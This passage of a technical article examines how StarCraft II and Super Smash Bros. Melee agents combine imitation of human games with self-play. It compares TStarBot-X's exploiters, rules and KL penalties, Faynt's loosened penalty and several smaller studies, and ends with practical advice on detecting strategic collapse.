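The Tencent team kept the supervised starting policy, the KL penalty, and z with its pseudo-rewards. They took their targets from 174 human games on the training map, all won by players with an MMR of at least 6,200, so the agent did not spend time on weak players' plans. They based the pseudo-rewards on four separate distances, one each for build order, units, effects and upgrades. They say this follows AlphaStar's configuration, which suggests that AlphaStar also had four types of pseudo-reward.

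Imitation needed more care than AlphaStar's article suggests. A network trained on human actions in their natural proportions won 68% of games against the built-in Elite bot. Sampling routine actions less often and rare ones up to ten times more often raised the win rate to 85%, and fine-tuning on expert games then raised it to 90%.

They first tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several repetitions it settled within a few days on an early attack, either a rush with Zerglings (fast melee units that take few resources to build) or a push with Roaches (sturdier units that attack from a distance). Agents across the whole league used few kinds of units.

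Han and colleagues suspect that the agents did not explore enough, and their account of the exploiters supports this. AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for about a day between resets, while TStarBot-X's exploiters would have needed more than ten days to train for the same number of steps. With fewer steps, TStarBot-X's exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never reset, and they fell further behind as training went on. They also started from a weaker policy. AlphaStar's supervised agents had reached Diamond, while TStarBot-X's lost games to human players in Platinum, the league below.

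An exploiter that nearly always loses does little to change how the main agent plays, and prioritized matchmaking pairs the two less and less often. The human signals alone did not make up for this, although the experiment does not rule out that the league would have narrowed even faster without them.

### Starting exploiters from different strategies

The team's first remedy was to give exploiters different starting points. The team fine-tuned the supervised policy separately on six sets of human games, each featuring one of the following: Hydralisks, Lurkers, Mutalisks, the Roach upgrade Tunneling Claws, the Nydus Network (which moves troops across the map), or an attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from the Mutalisk policy can already build Mutalisks, so it can use its limited training to learn to win with them.

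They also changed how exploiters reset. At the end of a training period, an exploiter could continue from an earlier copy that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If several copies qualified, it continued from the one closest to 50%, excluding any that a later exploiter had continued from. It returned to its supervised policy only if no copy qualified. Promising strategies could therefore improve over several periods, without further training being spent on those that had stopped working or already won too often.

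The exploiters' rewards depended on their starting policy. The table shows how often each reward was active.

| Agent | Winning | Build order | Units, effects and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Always | 25% | 25% each |
| Exploiters from the standard supervised policy | Always | Never | Never |
| Exploiters from a policy fine-tuned on one strategy | Always | 25% | Always |

This division suits the exploiters' different roles. An exploiter looking for any weakness can choose its own strategy, while a Lurker specialist has a constant incentive to build Lurkers but can usually vary its opening. However, the paper contradicts itself about the specialists. A later passage says they used only the reward for winning, took their targets from games that used their strategy, and had a stronger KL penalty towards their starting policy. It is therefore unclear whether the pseudo-rewards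 or the penalty kept them to their strategies.

It is unclear whether AlphaStar's exploiters trained with pseudo-rewards. Han and colleagues write that only its main agents used z, which suggests that the exploiters trained without them.

### Hand-written rules and a moving reference

The second remedy was to teach the main agent some basic responses directly. Human players can read that Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks and which buildings they require. An agent has to discover this from games in which the relevant decision may come up once in thousands of steps. The researchers wrote six rules, such as building a Hydralisk Den or a Spire after seeing enemy aircraft. When a rule applied, they added the loss

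KL(π_expert ‖ π_θ)

where π_expert puts its probability on the actions that the rule recommends. This is a forward KL, and in all other situations the loss is zero.

The third remedy was a KL penalty towards the main agent's own recent past. The league stored a copy of the main agent about every twelve hours, and the new penalty was

KL(π_(t−1) ‖ π_t)

where π_(t−1) is the previous stored copy and π_t is the current policy. It applied only in the first four minutes of a game. The researchers added it for the last 15 of the 57 days, because they thought that staying close to a weak supervised policy was holding the main agent back.

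The paper's formula for the overall loss still includes the penalty for diverging from the supervised policy, so the new penalty did not replace it. The paper does not mention reducing the old penalty's weight. If the weight was not reduced, the new penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making updates steadier.

A moving reference also protects much less against forgetting. Suppose the probability of an opening halves every twelve hours, falling from 10% to 0.08% after seven periods. The divergence from the previous copy never exceeds about 0.02, but the divergence from the original policy grows to 0.39. The moving penalty slows each change but does not push the agent back towards a strategy it has already lost.

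### What the TStarBot-X experiments measured

The team compared four leagues, each trained for a week with the full hardware: the copy of AlphaStar's league, one with the new exploiters, one that added the rules, and one that also added the moving reference. The new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but improved the league only slightly. The rules helped a little, and the moving reference significantly improved both the main agent and the league.

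As in AlphaStar's own ablation, the components were added cumulatively, so the measured effect of each depends on the order. Every league used z, the pseudo-rewards and the penalty towards the supervised policy, so the comparison shows what helped when these human signals were already present, but not what each signal contributed.

The new exploiters used many more kinds of units, buildings and upgrades than those in the copied league, partly because the researchers had started most of them from policies trained on particular units. A better test of the main agent is how it played without a target against opponents with different strategies. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which can detect hidden units, against Lurkers, which attack from underground. But both responses follow the hand-written rules, so they are weak evidence that the agent discovered how to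 adapt by itself.

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four human players. Its 24 wins against two Master players are weaker evidence of its skill, because both had to play Zerg but specialized in other races. It won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmasters. Unlike the AlphaStar that played on the ladder, it did not have to move a camera to give certain commands or to see enemy units in full detail. About half the time, it received one of its 25 best targets. One Grandmaster praised its varied strategies, but some of that variety came from the targets.

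Han and colleagues also examined the replays of AlphaStar's games against people. In every game against another Zerg player, AlphaStar's Zerg agent built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers (a stronger form of Roach) and Queens. This fits the LessWrong essay's complaint that the Zerg agents were predictable. But the final agent played just six ladder games against Zerg, and the same few units can support different attacks. TStarBot-X's main agent also preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers when it played against itself, so these units may be a good choice in this matchup.

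### Stronger agents from smaller leagues

Later StarCraft AI teams reported strong results with less computing power than AlphaStar. In *SCC*, Wang and colleagues (2021) used about a tenth as much computation. Their agent beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals in a live event. They say it discovered strategies they had not seen in human play.

SCC probably used human data much as AlphaStar did. Han and colleagues describe a Terran agent, apparently SCC, whose methods were similar to AlphaStar's apart from a modified network and three main agents for one race. They add that many details were unclear at the time. If SCC did keep a penalty for departing from human play, its new strategies would be evidence that such a penalty need not prevent an agent from discovering them, though this would depend on the penalty's strength.

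Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the exploiters goals in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. They describe AlphaStar's exploiters as unconditioned, which further supports the view that those exploiters did not follow z. Their agent, ROA-Star, also learned to model its opponent so that it could respond to the opponent's strategy during the game, which a fixed z does not help with. They claim superhuman play with orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar.

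Both TStarBot-X and ROA-Star therefore directed their exploiters towards particular strategies, whereas AlphaStar had relied on resets to produce variety. Directing exploiters makes sense for a small league, which lacks the compute for hundreds of restarts that may or may not produce new strategies. Making everything smaller is less promising. In mini-AlphaStar, Liu and colleagues kept AlphaStar's design but reduced its settings, and the performance was disappointing, as described earlier.

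Human games can also shape what an agent can easily do, without a separate reward for doing it. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* extracts macro-actions, which are common sequences of actions, from expert demonstrations. The agent chooses among these sequences, which makes the action space about ten times smaller, and trains against increasingly difficult opponents.

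### Three ways to stay close to human play

Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, trained a Protoss agent on one PC with one graphics card. The agent first imitated about 18,000 games on a single map, then trained against the game's built-in bots for about 16 million decisions. It received a human build order as input but no reward for following it. He rewarded it for winning, destroying enemy units and buildings, and collecting resources.

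He compared three ways to keep the agent close to human play. In the first, the agent continued to imitate replays while it learned from its own games, with no KL penalty. The other two used a KL penalty towards the supervised policy, which had an LSTM memory like the agent's. In the second, the supervised policy used the agent's memory, which it gradually became less able to interpret as the agent changed during training. In the third, the supervised policy followed each game from the start and kept its own memory.

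The table shows wins in 300 games against each level of bot, 100 for each race.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 190 | 60 | 5 |
| Continued imitation of replays | 286 | 151 | 44 |
| KL penalty, reference uses the agent's memory | 286 | 168 | 28 |
| KL penalty, reference keeps its own memory | 294 | 192 | 12 |

The agent without the KL penalty developed what Opanowicz calls the most unusual strategy of the three. It built several Gateways, produced about ten Zealots (basic infantry) as fast as possible, and attacked in small waves. He says this was "presumably" due to the missing penalty. This is plausible because continued imitation trains the network on situations from human games, whereas the penalty also covers situations the agent reaches in its own play.

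But two other settings differed, and both favoured a rush. This agent trained only against the Easy Zerg bot, which a simple attack can beat, while the other two faced a mix of Easy and Medium bots. It also discounted future rewards more heavily, at 0.995 per decision instead of 0.999. A win 500 decisions away was worth 0.995^500, or 8% of an immediate win, compared with 61% for the other agents. These settings would have made a quick attack attractive even with a penalty. The attack was also "unusual" only in a relative sense, since early infantry attacks are common among people.

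This agent was specialized. It won 83 of 100 games against Medium Terran bots but only 21 against Medium Protoss bots, while the agent whose reference kept its own memory won between 54 and 72, depending on the race. The rush also won the most games against Hard bots, so how good a narrow strategy looks can depend on the test. Opanowicz trained only one agent in each way, which makes small differences unreliable, but his third version also had the steadiest training.

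### Loosening the penalty in Faynt

In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) applied human-anchored self-play to Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game in which two players try to knock each other off a platform. They first trained two networks, with 10 million and 75 million parameters, to imitate about 840,000 ranked human games. They then focused the training on the games' winners, especially highly ranked ones, and also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's predictions. Finally, the agents trained through self-play, with a KL penalty for diverging from their supervised policies. Slippi-AI, an earlier Melee program, had combined imitation and self-play in the same way.

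Faynt has no equivalent of z. The agent gained 1 point for taking one of the opponent's lives and 0.01 for each percentage point of damage, plus small rewards for positioning. As in OpenAI Five, the developers subtracted the opponent's reward from each player's. These rewards arrive within seconds of the actions that earn them, much sooner than feedback on a strategy arrives in StarCraft.

The 10-million-parameter agent stopped improving during its first run. The checkpoint chosen for further training won 6 of 34 games against Slippi-AI's Master version and none of 34 against its Grandmaster version. Nearly doubling the training gave similar results. The team then started a second run from that checkpoint with much looser settings.

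| Setting | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reverse KL to the supervised policy | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Weight on the forward KL to the supervised policy | 0 | 0.003 |
| Weight on the KL to the policy that played the latest games | 0 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the policy gradient | 1 | 3 |
| Time for a future reward to lose half its value | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Built-in opponent's share of the policy loss | 50% | None |

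They also reset the optimizers, which store information from earlier updates. The weight on the reverse KL fell by a factor of 33 while the weight on the policy gradient tripled, so the reverse KL became about 100 times weaker relative to the policy gradient.

The agent improved quickly. Against MIMIC, another Melee program that had learned from human games, its lead rose from 0.9 to 2.5 lives per minute in about seven hours. The damage it received fell by more than two thirds in about eleven hours. Late in the first run, its divergence from the supervised policy had barely changed, rising from 0.0043 to 0.0047 per decision over more than 1,000 training steps, but it rose to 0.14 in the second run.

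It is unclear how much the weaker penalty contributed to the improvement, because other settings changed at the same time. Janati and colleagues also ran versions with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.03, leaving the other new settings the same. Like the version with 0.003, both more than halved the damage received and won every game in a set of 50 against Slippi-AI's Master and Diamond versions. Against two stronger opponents, lower weights gave better average results, but the differences between 0.003 and 0.01 were within the margin of error. Even at 0.03, the penalty was ten times weaker relative to the policy gradient than in the first run, so isolating its effect would have required a run with the old ratio and all the other new settings.

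The final 10-million-parameter Faynt agent won 240 of 244 games against fourteen versions of Slippi-AI, with both sides playing the same character. Those opponents had a built-in reaction delay of 21 or 24 frames (about a third of a second), and Faynt had none. However, this agent also won all 68 games against a version of Slippi-AI without a delay, up from 23 before reinforcement learning. The larger agent, which kept the original penalty of 0.1, improved from 25 to 58 wins in the same test, so it made substantial progress despite the strong penalty.

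Faynt played only Fox, one of 26 characters, during reinforcement learning, but its results with other characters improved. Against one Slippi-AI version that uses twelve characters, the smaller agent went from winning 8 of 24 games to winning all 24, although the stages differed. Much of what it learned as Fox must have been useful for other characters. Such transfer is less likely between StarCraft strategies that require different buildings and armies.

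### Practical choices

A strategy target such as z makes the most sense in a game where the benefit of an early decision comes much later, where plans counter one another in cycles, and where a replay contains a simple record of each plan. StarCraft II meets all three conditions. Faynt made great progress without a target in a game with much faster feedback, but its developers did not measure strategic variety, so their results show only that a target was unnecessary for strength.

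Before reinforcement learning begins, developers should give the supervised policy each target and check how often it follows the plan and how often it wins. If the policy cannot carry out a plan at all, a reward for the plan is unlikely to be enough to teach it. Developers can then remove poor targets, as the Tencent team did by using only expert wins, or fine-tune separate starting policies on the plans that matter most. Separate policies need only a filter on the replays and no measure of distance between strategies. They also make it easier to give a rare strategy more training than its popularity among human players would give it.

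No single penalty weight suits every system, because the scale of the rewards, the weight on the policy gradient and the direction of the KL all affect how strongly a given penalty weight restrains the agent. Tracking playing strength and divergence from the supervised policy is more useful than copying a weight from another system. If the agent is already much stronger than the supervised policy, and both strength and divergence have stopped rising, the penalty may be limiting further improvement.

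To test whether the imitation penalty can be relaxed, developers can start several runs from the same checkpoint and change only the penalty's weight. One run should keep the old weight as a control, and the others might divide it by three, ten and thirty. If a lower weight improves results against varied opponents without narrowing the agent's strategies, developers can reasonably relax the penalty. In a game like StarCraft, they could relax it for army control but keep it for the opening, where agents choose their strategies. A forward KL is the better choice for the opening because it penalizes the agent for dropping openings that humans play. If the supervised policy has a memory, it should keep its own memory state throughout each game.

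Playing strength alone will not reveal a collapse, since TStarBot-X's main agent improved while settling on a single early attack. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy is at each decision, is also an unreliable indicator. In Faynt's second run, it fell from 0.74 to 0.33, equivalent to a drop from about 2.1 equally likely commands to 1.4. The policy may have had fewer strategies, or it may have become more certain how to carry them out.

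The most direct test is to have the agent play at least 100 games without a target, against several kinds of opponents, and classify its opening and army in each game. An opening it uses 5% of the time then has less than a 1% chance of not appearing. Developers should repeat the count with targets, to distinguish strategies the agent can no longer play from those it plays only when given a target. They should also check its results against each kind of specialist separately, because an average can hide a plan that beats one kind of opponent and loses to another. Each training run needs its own count as well. In TStarBot-X's copied league, some runs ended with Zerglings and others with Roaches, so pooling them would have made each agent look more varied than it was.
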